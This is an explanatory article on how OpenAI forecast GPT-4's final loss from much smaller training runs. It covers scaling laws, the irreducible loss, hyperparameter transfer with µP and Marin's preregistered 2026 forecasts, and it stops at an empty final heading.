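# Predicting GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs

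## Background: compute, loss and scaling laws before GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company had forecast some aspects of the model's performance using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecasts relied on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers had already studied such formulas for several years, and OpenAI adopted their methods and most of their vocabulary.

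### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to slightly raise the probability of the token that did come next. Pre-training repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers usually follow it with post-training, which prepares the model for use, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

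Loss is the average penalty for a language model's predictions of the next token, and lower is better. The penalty for a single token is log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. For example, if the model gave "tea" a probability of 1/2 in "she put the kettle on and made some tea", the penalty for that token is 1 bit. At a probability of 1/8 it would be 3 bits, and at 1 it would be zero. If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16, the penalties are 1, 2, 1 and 4 bits, so its loss is 2 bits per token.

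A model that has learned nothing would spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) uses the loss of such a model as the upper limit, which is about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Many papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats instead; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss also depends on the test text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so losses from different tests are not comparable.

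### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates it as about six operations per parameter for each training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

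OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and describes it as similar to GPT-4 in training compute, though this is a rough estimate inferred from benchmark scores. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

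A laboratory cannot learn by trial and error at this scale because, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) notes, it is typically feasible to train such a model only once. OpenAI likewise said it was interested in prediction because extensive tuning was not feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's, so the choices had to be based on small runs. A forecast also provides a check on the large run, because a loss well above the predicted value suggests that something has gone wrong in training. If the forecast covers abilities as well as loss, it can inform decisions about safety and deployment before the model exists.

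### Power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured how the loss changed. It followed a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. For compute C, a power law has the form

L(C) = A × C^(−α)

where A and α are positive constants estimated from the data. Multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount, whatever the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. That is a small return. Halving the loss at this rate would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million times as much.

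Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − α log C, a straight line with slope −α. Plots of scaling laws therefore use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal factors, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the line by the same distance. Extrapolation looks easy on such a plot because it only requires extending a straight line.

### The irreducible loss

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the line flattening at the upper end of their range, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect language model would have some loss, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out.

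Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, dealt with this by adding a constant:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

They called L∞ the irreducible loss and the remaining term the reducible loss. Only the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The irreducible loss is 1 bit, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, a far steeper fall than real language models show. The last column gives the losses predicted by a power law without L∞, fitted to the first two results.

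| Relative compute | Reducible loss (bits) | Total loss (bits) | Power law without a constant (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.59 |

On logarithmic axes, the total loss falls steadily at first and then flattens as it nears the irreducible loss. The power law without a constant keeps falling in a straight line, and by the fourth row it predicts a loss that no model could reach. Subtracting the irreducible loss from each result gives a straight line.

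The same thing happens with real models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits the formula to small models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and compares the extrapolations with larger Pythia models. Without a constant, the formula underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats (0.72 bits). Adding the constant cut the average error on the larger models from about 22% to 5.9% for one version of the family, and to 10.2% for another trained on de-duplicated data.

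The meaning of the constant is less certain. Henighan and colleagues interpreted it as the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal model. They obtained usable estimates for images, video and mathematics problems, but not a meaningful one for language, even with data from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. A constant can also improve a fit for no obvious reason. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a different type of network that could in principle reach zero loss, yet the formula still fitted much better with a constant included. It is therefore safer to treat L∞ as a fitted number than as a measurement of the entropy of language.

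### Model size against data

A given amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger, with the best model size growing as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues took this to mean that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens.

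Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, revised this advice. They trained over 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, or by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the irreducible loss. The second term is the cost of a finite model and the third the cost of finite training.

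Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their result on a new model. DeepMind's existing model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, but the fits implied that the best model for the same compute would have between 40 and 70 billion. So they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on over four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other test. This tested the prediction at large scale, but the evidence was thin, as they acknowledged, because there were only two comparable large runs. Their finding became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget, and that developers now often train small models on far more tokens than it suggests because small models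 are cheaper to run.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the gap between the Kaplan and Hoffmann results to Kaplan and colleagues leaving some parameters out of their count, combined with the small scale of their models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result, then corrected it step by step. With the original choices, the best model size grew as C^0.84. Counting the operations in the model's final layer lowered the exponent to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up (the opening phase of training, in which the adjustments start small) lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues.

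These faults affected the smallest models most. The uncounted final layer, for example, accounted for roughly 10% of the operations in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Such an error changes the slope of the fitted line, so predictions become less accurate the further the line is extended.

### Fitting and forecasting

The curve that best fits known results may not best predict results that weren't used to choose it. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) gives an example with an image classifier. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 all fit the results from up to 500 million training examples almost equally well. The curve with an exponent of −0.24 fit best, but the one with −0.40 best predicted the results with two to four times as much data, at one to two billion examples.

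Much of the difficulty comes from the irreducible loss, because small models' losses are far above it and give little information about its value. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeated the same fit on independent samples of training runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, and their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) show that uncertainty about the exponent also makes the forecast's error grow with the logarithm of the distance extrapolated.

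It is therefore useful to state a forecast's extrapolation distance, which is the ratio of the target model's compute to that of the largest model in the fit. Forecasts can be accurate even at long distances. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, contains predictions for five models outside the fit, at distances of up to 113, and the largest error was 0.66%. But Bryant and Liu note that a fit applies to one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe, so the small models need to be built and trained in the same way as the large one.

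In a back-test, researchers hide the results of large models that already exist and predict them from smaller ones. This is a fair check of a method, but the researchers may have tried several formulas and kept the one that worked. They can't do this with a preregistered forecast, because it is recorded before anyone knows the result. If the record is public, outsiders can confirm when the forecast was made.

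### Loss and benchmark scores

Most people outside a laboratory care less about loss than about whether a model can write a working program or answer an exam question. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss, because loss averages small gains over a very large number of tokens, while a benchmark may have a few hundred items and count each as right or wrong.

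A multiple-choice question with four answers can be scored by which one the model gives the highest probability. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the loss on it falls from 1.74 to 1.32 bits, but the score may not change, because a wrong answer may still have a higher probability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on wrong answers as the reason multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improved reliably with scale. They also describe evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities if their training data is the same. Loss is therefore informative about ability, even where nobody can predict which abilities a given loss will bring.

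People who forecast scores by judgement have also had trouble. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that 73 forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that score in March 2022.

OpenAI's announcement of 14 March 2023, *GPT-4*, reported that the company had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code from models trained with 10,000 times less compute, and the model's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with 1,000 times less. It also gave the task Hindsight Neglect as an example of what was still hard to predict. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

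## The forecast of GPT-4's final loss

OpenAI forecast what GPT-4's loss on a body of the company's own code would be after pre-training. It explained the method in a short passage of its technical report, with one chart.

### How OpenAI made the forecast

OpenAI first trained a series of small models using what it called the same methodology as GPT-4, but did not say what this covered. Each small model has to share the large model's design, data and recipe, and it also has to complete its own training. Towards the end of a run, developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and the loss drops as they do. A large model stopped halfway is therefore a poor substitute for a smaller one that has finished.

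OpenAI then measured the small models' losses on the code and fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants estimated from the results. This is Henighan and colleagues' formula with different letters: b is the exponent, which is negative, and c is the irreducible loss.

The last step was to put GPT-4's compute into the fitted formula. OpenAI's chart gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so C equals 1 for GPT-4 and the forecast is a + c.

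A curve with compute as its only variable also needs a rule for dividing the compute between model size and data. OpenAI did not disclose its rule. In a 2024 lecture on scaling laws at MIT, Phillip Isola was asked whether the chart assumed a constant amount of data. He did not know, but said that researchers usually assume the best amount of data for each level of compute.

OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began and, by its own account, used no partial results from the run. The absence of partial results matters more than the timing, because loss falls quickly at the start of training and then more slowly and smoothly, so results from the first part of the run would have made the final loss much easier to predict. OpenAI wrote on its web page that it had predicted the loss "in advance", which here means after the run began but before it ended.

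### Why loss, and why code

OpenAI chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures when models differ widely in compute. It is also the quantity that training directly reduces.

Loss is also more useful than a coding score when the fit includes very small models. A tiny model can't write a working program, so it scores zero on a coding test, and a series of zeros doesn't show how performance improves with scale. Its loss is still meaningful, because loss starts to fall long before a model can complete any task.

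The code came from OpenAI's internal codebase, a large and convenient source that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-4's training data. The test needs held-out text because a model may memorise passages it sees in training, which would make its loss on them misleadingly low. Larger models generally memorise more, so test text in the training data could also make the fitted curve too steep.

Test questions are hard to keep out of training data that includes much of the public internet. While checking GPT-4's benchmark results, OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally ended up in the training set, and it left that benchmark out of its results. Private code is less likely to leak this way. The online notes *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff discussing GPT-4.5, a successor model, and saying that their internal codebase was still their best held-out test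 because they knew it was "not out there". They also joked that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds a company's code).

But because the test set is private, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement. The result is also hard to compare with losses published elsewhere. On the chart, GPT-4's loss is roughly 1.2 bits per word, which means the model gave the correct next word a probability of about 0.44 (a geometric average). That would be a very low loss for ordinary English prose, but code is more repetitive, and OpenAI did not explain how it counted words in code.

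### How far the forecast reached

OpenAI described the gap in compute between the small models and GPT-4 in three ways. In the technical report's abstract, it referred to models with no more than 1/1,000th of GPT-4's compute. In the report's passage on loss, it referred to models "using at most 10,000x less compute". On its web page, it gave the same figure without "at most".

The abstract's limit is the easiest to explain because it covers both of OpenAI's forecasts. The largest models used for the coding forecast were trained with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the largest used for the loss forecast with about a ten-thousandth, so a single limit for both has to be the looser one, about a thousandth.

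OpenAI must have meant by "at most 10,000x less" that none of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Taken literally, the phrase means that even the smallest had at least a ten-thousandth, but the chart includes much smaller models. Its horizontal axis starts at 100p, where p stands for pico, or 10⁻¹², so the smallest model had about 10⁻¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, of GPT-4's compute. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, also reads the chart as covering a ten-billion-fold range. The largest of the small models is at about 100µ, or 10⁻⁴, which matches the 10,000x figure.

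The wording on the web page is closer to this, but readers could take it to mean that all the small models were the same size. Their training compute spanned about six orders of magnitude, and the forecast extended the curve by another four, a factor of about 10,000.

As a rough estimate, if GPT-4 used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for the similar Claude 3 Opus, the largest small model would have used 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. With 20 training tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter for each token, that is enough to train a model of about 3.7 billion parameters on 73 billion tokens. The smallest would have had about 3.7 million parameters and 73 million tokens, and one data-centre chip could have trained it in perhaps a minute. OpenAI has confirmed none of these figures, and it may have divided the compute differently.

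### A worked example

OpenAI did not publish its fitted constants, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the loss in bits per word really follows

L(C) = 0.25·C^(−0.08) + 1.0

with GPT-4's compute again set to 1. The smallest model, at 10⁻¹⁰, has a loss of 2.58, and the largest small model, at 10⁻⁴, has a loss of 1.52. GPT-4's loss will be 0.25 + 1.0, or 1.25.

A pure power law, which leaves out the constant, is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Drawn through the same two small models, it predicts a loss of 1.07 for GPT-4, which is 0.18 bits too low.

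| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Loss with the constant (bits per word) | Pure power law (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ (smallest model) | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| 10⁻⁴ (largest small model) | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 10⁻² | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| 1 (GPT-4) | 1.25 | 1.07 |

The two curves agree at both ends of the small models' range, so a forecaster needs a model from the middle to tell which curve is right. At 10⁻⁷, the curve with the constant gives a loss of 1.91 and the pure power law gives 1.98. If a model of that size has a loss of 1.91, the line must be bending, and the forecaster can allow for the bend before training anything large.

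Three measurements are enough to calculate the constant. If they are equally spaced on the logarithmic axis, with losses L₁, L₂ and L₃, the reducible losses fall by the same factor at each step. So (L₁ − c)(L₃ − c) = (L₂ − c)², and solving this gives

c = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

With unrounded losses at 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, the formula returns 1.0, as it should.

Measured losses contain some noise, partly because two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different losses. If the middle loss is measured 0.01 bits too high, the estimate of c drops from 1.0 to 0.93, but the forecast for GPT-4 drops only from 1.25 to 1.23. If the middle loss is 0.01 bits too low, c rises to 1.06 and the forecast to 1.27. The forecast changes much less than c because the other two constants in the fit change to compensate. This helps explain how a company could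 forecast loss well even though Henighan and colleagues had been unable to find a meaningful irreducible loss for language.

The width of the range matters too. If the forecaster had used only models between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, a pure power law through the two ends would differ from the true curve by less than 0.002 bits in the middle, which ordinary noise could easily hide. It would still predict 1.16 for GPT-4, an error of 0.09 bits. Very small models take little compute to train and make the bend easier to see, but they are useful only if the same formula applies to them, and it often fails for the smallest models. The faults that Porian and colleagues found in Kaplan and colleagues' work, for instance, distorted the results for the smallest models most.

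### Settings that carry over to larger models

The example assumes that every model is trained about as well as its size allows. How well a model is trained depends on its hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the typical size of the parameters' random starting values. If developers tune the small models carefully but train the large one with an unsuitable learning rate, its loss will be higher than forecast, even if the formula is right for well-tuned models.

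Developers can try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but not on a model they can afford to train only once. They have to use small models to find good settings for the large one, and copying the settings unchanged does not usually work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Tensor Programs V* with a simple image classifier. As they increased its width, the number of units in each layer, from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network performed very badly when trained with the narrowest one's best rate, and such a run may fail altogether.

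They explain the cause with a toy network that has one input, one output and n units between them. The input reaches the units through n weights, U₁ to Uₙ, and the units reach the output through another n weights, V₁ to Vₙ. The output is the input multiplied by

V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ

In the standard setup, which most software uses by default, each U starts with a typical size of 1 and each V with a typical size of 1/√n. The positive and negative products partly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of about 1 at any width.

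Training upsets this balance. With a learning rate of 1, the first adjustment changes each V to V + θU and each U to U + θV, where θ is a moderate number that depends on the training example. Multiplying these out produces several new terms, including

θ(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)

Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels, and this term is about θn. One adjustment therefore moves the output by roughly 256θ at a width of 256 and 8,192θ at a width of 8,192, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network is far too high for the wide one.

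*Tensor Programs V* solves this problem with the Maximal Update Parametrization, or µP, which Yang and Hu had introduced in earlier work. µP scales each layer's starting values and learning rates according to the width. In the toy network, each V starts with a typical size of 1/n, the learning rate for V is divided by n and the learning rate for U is multiplied by n. The troublesome term is then about θ at every width. Large language models need further rules, including some for Adam, a widely used training algorithm, but the aim is still for an adjustment to have about the same effect in a wide network as in a narrow one.

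Under µP, the learning rate that was best for an image classifier of width 128 was also best at 8,192. This lets developers use a procedure called µTransfer, in which they set up the large model in µP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings to the large model without tuning it.

Yang and colleagues tested µTransfer on two language models. They tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train BERT-large, a Google model with 350 million. The trained model beat BERT-large's published scores, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also used settings from a model with 40 million parameters to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. This model also beat the published results, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full pre-training run.

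In the standard setup, wider networks did not always do better than narrower ones, and some did worse than µP networks of the same width even with the best learning rate. Under µP, wider networks did better throughout training. Forecasting with a scaling law requires this regularity, because a fitted curve is of little use if some larger models do worse for reasons unrelated to their size.

The method's theory covers only changes in width. For depth (the number of layers), batch size (the amount of text used for each adjustment) and length of training, *Tensor Programs V* provides only experimental evidence, all from transformers, the type of network used in language models. Settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer. The largest language model tested had 6.7 billion parameters and needed far less compute than GPT-4.

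There are good reasons to suspect that OpenAI used µTransfer, or something like it, for GPT-4. Microsoft's *µTransfer* announcement describes the work as a collaboration with OpenAI researchers and suggests that the technique could speed up research on GPT-3's "potentially larger successors". Five of the ten people who wrote Yang and colleagues' paper worked at OpenAI, and all five later appear in OpenAI's list of people who worked on GPT-4's pre-training:

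| OpenAI author of *Tensor Programs V* | Role in GPT-4's pre-training |
|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki | Overall lead and optimization lead |
| Szymon Sidor | Optimization vice lead |
| David Farhi | Manager of the optimization team |
| Nick Ryder | Architecture and data lead |
| Igor Babuschkin | Member of the optimization and architecture group |

OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used the method. In its technical report, it wrote only that it had developed "infrastructure and optimization methods" that behave predictably at different scales. The report cites *Tensor Programs V* in the introduction, among 34 works on language models and related topics, but not in the section on predictable scaling. Some researchers have taken the citation as a hint that OpenAI used the method.

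OpenAI could also have made its forecast without µP, because a forecast needs settings that suit each model size but doesn't depend on how developers find them. Developers can tune several small models separately, see how the best learning rate changes with size, and extend the trend to larger models. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, compared the learning rates of GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and other models trained in the standard setup. The rates varied with model size, and finding them had taken a lot of expensive manual tuning.

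### A test of the training system

OpenAI presented the loss forecast as a way to check that its training system would work at large scale. The system was new, since OpenAI had rebuilt all of its deep learning software and designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, in the two years before GPT-4's release. About a year before the release, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the system. It found and fixed some bugs and "improved our theoretical foundations", but did not say what the improvements were.

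The GPT-4 run that followed was unusually stable by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI described GPT-4 as its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict. The company has not published a loss forecast for GPT-3.5, so it is unclear whether it tried to make one, or whether an inaccurate forecast helped it find the bugs.

A final loss that matches the forecast is good evidence that nothing went badly wrong as training was scaled up. Many faults appear only in large runs. Rounding errors can build up in a bigger network, thousands of chips can fall out of sync, and a learning rate that worked on small models can become too high. Any of these can push the loss above the forecast without stopping the run. A loss well below the forecast would also be worth investigating, since some of the test text might have leaked into the training data.

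Comparing the large model's final loss with the forecast can't detect a fault that affects models of every size equally. If poor training data raises every model's loss by 5%, the fitted curve will also be 5% too high, and the large model's loss will still match it. A correct forecast therefore shows that the large run performed as well as the small runs implied, but a different training recipe might still have done better.

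According to Isola, laboratories choose between designs by fitting a curve for each, extending the curves to full scale, and training at that scale only the design with the lowest predicted loss. The design that does best in small runs may not do best at full scale. Suppose a rival to the recipe in the worked example has a loss of 0.38·C^(−0.03) + 1.0. With 10⁻⁴ of GPT-4's compute, the rival is slightly ahead, with a loss of 1.50 against 1.52, but at GPT-4's scale it is well behind, at 1.38 against 1.25. Isola offers this method as an explanation of GPT-4's design, but OpenAI has not said how it compared designs.

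### What outsiders can check

OpenAI wrote that the fitted curve predicted GPT-4's loss "with high accuracy", but did not give the error as a number. Readers can judge the error only from the chart, where GPT-4's point lies on the dotted line that represents the forecast.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word and the curve is nearly flat at GPT-4. In the worked example, a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute has a loss of 1.30, compared with 1.25 for GPT-4. On OpenAI's chart, that difference would be 1% of the axis, less than the width of a typical plotted dot. If the real curve is similarly flat, a reader couldn't tell an almost perfect forecast from one that was wrong by the equivalent of a tenfold difference in compute. The chart can still rule out large errors. The pure power law in the example was wrong by 0.18 bits, nearly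 4% of the axis, which a careful reader would notice.

OpenAI also left out the fitted constants and any uncertainty range. Without a range, readers can't tell whether GPT-4's loss was well within the method's expected error or matched the forecast partly by luck. It is also unclear whether OpenAI tried other formulas, excluded any small models from the fit, or made forecasts for other kinds of text that were less accurate.

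There was also no public record of the prediction before the result was known. In Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, Ryan Lowe, one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment work, says the company spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 after pre-training. OpenAI would therefore have known the final loss by about September 2022, but outsiders learned of the forecast and the result together, in March 2023. They have to rely on the company's word that it made the forecast early in the run and did not use partial results. They also can't know whether OpenAI would have published a forecast that failed.

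A company can prove the date of a forecast without revealing the forecast. It can first publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the forecast's text, and then release the text after training. Anyone can then recalculate the code to confirm that the text has not changed. An open project can publish the forecast outright, as Marin did with its loss forecasts in 2026.

None of this suggests that OpenAI's claim was false. Earlier research had found that loss follows smooth curves over wide ranges of compute, and an accurate forecast was plausible for a company that could train many small models in a consistent way. But outsiders can't measure the forecast's accuracy or repeat it. They would need the models' losses and compute to refit the curve, the code to measure the losses again, and the training recipe to train comparable models.

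OpenAI deliberately withheld details of GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Kahn that the main reason was to keep rivals from copying OpenAI's work quickly. He said safety would become a stronger reason in future, when models might have capabilities that could easily be very harmful. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the AI company Nomic, complained that OpenAI's 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set.

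These reasons apply more to some of the missing information than to the rest. The model's size and the makeup of its training data would have helped a competitor. The fitted exponent might have helped a little, because it shows how quickly OpenAI's models improve with compute. It is harder to see how the forecast's percentage error would have helped. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

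## Marin's public loss forecasts of 2026

Marin is an open project that trains language models and publishes them along with its code and training data. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to give academic researchers access to large-scale AI. In 2026 Marin forecast the final losses of several large training runs and recorded the forecasts before anyone knew the results.

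Other researchers had already forecast losses across similar increases in compute. Gadre and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and predicted the losses of two large runs, each from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One run had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, which matches the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, or 32 times as many tokens per parameter, which is closer to how developers now often train small models. At six operations per parameter per token, the runs used about 6 × 10²¹ and 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. But as with GPT-4, readers learned of the forecasts and the results together.

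### The Delphi forecast

Marin's forecast went further in absolute scale. *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026), by Will Held and the Marin community, describes Delphi, a suite of models of many sizes built to a single recipe. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, using 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the preregistered forecast of this model's final loss was accurate to within 0.2%. The largest models in the fit used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the forecast extrapolated to about 300 times that compute.

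To make such a forecast, Marin had to know how to divide any amount of compute between model size and data. It started with IsoFLOP groups, which are sets of models trained with the same compute, at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards. Within a group, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so the lowest loss is at some intermediate size. Hoffmann and colleagues had used this as one of their three methods.

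This table shows an invented group at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 million | 6.7 billion | 3.40 |
| 150 million | 3.3 billion | 3.30 |
| 300 million | 1.7 billion | 3.34 |

With model size on a logarithmic axis, a parabola through these points reaches its minimum at about 174 million parameters, where the loss is 3.297. This size is 16% larger than the middle model, but the loss is only 0.003 nats lower. The curve is so flat near its minimum that a forecaster can misjudge the best size by a fair amount and still predict the loss well.

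Repeating this at each budget gives a series of best model sizes and lowest losses. The forecaster can extrapolate from the best sizes to choose the large model's size, and from the lowest losses to predict its loss.

Some models in a group are deliberately a poor use of compute. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes one with 6.7 billion parameters but only 7 billion training tokens, about one per parameter. At the largest Delphi model's ratio of 25 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 1.4 billion parameters on 35 billion tokens. Marin included the oversized model to measure how quickly the loss rises, for a fixed amount of compute, as model size increases past the size that minimizes it.

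The forecast also depends heavily on the largest models in the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page from follow-on work, covers a later stage of training in which Delphi models are trained on more mathematics. It fits the usual formula with an irreducible loss to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and compares the predictions with runs of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP that were excluded from the fit. A slider lowers the upper limit of the fit. According to the page, the predictions get worse at a limit of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the fit collapses at lower limits.

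### Training settings

Every model in the fit also needs suitable hyperparameters. Delphi sets them with a version of Complete(d)P, a successor to µP that covers depth, batch size and length of training as well as width. Marin added a correction for longer runs, which multiplies the learning rate by

(T₀/T)^0.3

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion, the length of a reference run. The largest Delphi run had about 250 times as many tokens as the reference, so the correction cut its learning rate to 19% of what it would otherwise have been. The batch size changed as well. The published token and step counts imply that the 6.7-billion-parameter model processed 32 sequences of text at each step and the largest model 2,048.

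Delphi also omits weight decay, a setting that doesn't transfer between model sizes under µTransfer. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, and developers normally have to choose how strongly to apply it. Delphi's training algorithm, AdamH, instead holds the overall size of each of the main weight matrices at its starting value, which makes weight decay unnecessary.

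For its later and larger models, Marin estimated the learning-rate rule from experiments. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives the fitted formula for a model with 535 billion parameters. Doubling either the training tokens or the width lowers the learning rate by about 21%, and quadrupling the batch size doubles it. As with the loss curve, the developers have to assume that a pattern in small runs continues at a scale where they can't test it.

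### Earlier failures

Marin had learned why it needed such rules from a much less orderly run in 2025, when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model using largely the same optimiser and schedule as its earlier 8-billion-parameter model. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team "yolo'd the hypers", meaning it chose the hyperparameters without much testing. The loss then began to spike. Marin's retrospective lists several changes the team made during the run in response, including a tighter limit on the size of adjustments and a rule for skipping bad steps. The team eventually also added a step to the architecture that keeps some of the model's internal values from growing too large.

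The model turned out well, but a scaling law could hardly have predicted its loss. The team changed the recipe during training, so no set of small models could have been trained with the same one.

Some faults are hard to see even in careful small runs. Before launching the 535-billion-parameter model, Marin tried applying AdamH's constraint to the embedding, the table of numbers that represents each token. A small test model seemed to train normally. The gradient, which is used to adjust the model during training, spiked to at most about 6 times its typical size. With a learning rate just 1.2 times higher for the embedding, the largest spike was about 60 times the typical size, and at 1.4 times higher it was about 700. Marin removed the constraint from the embedding.

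Dial describes two other faults. An error in a calculation split across several chips made the weights of the model's final layer collapse, but only in about one run in ten and one step in 10,000. Without a penalty on very large outputs, the loss also blew up when Marin trained a model on far more tokens than the compute-optimal amount. A curve fitted to the final losses of healthy small runs can't predict faults like these, so its forecast depends on the developers finding them first.

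### How accurate 0.2% is

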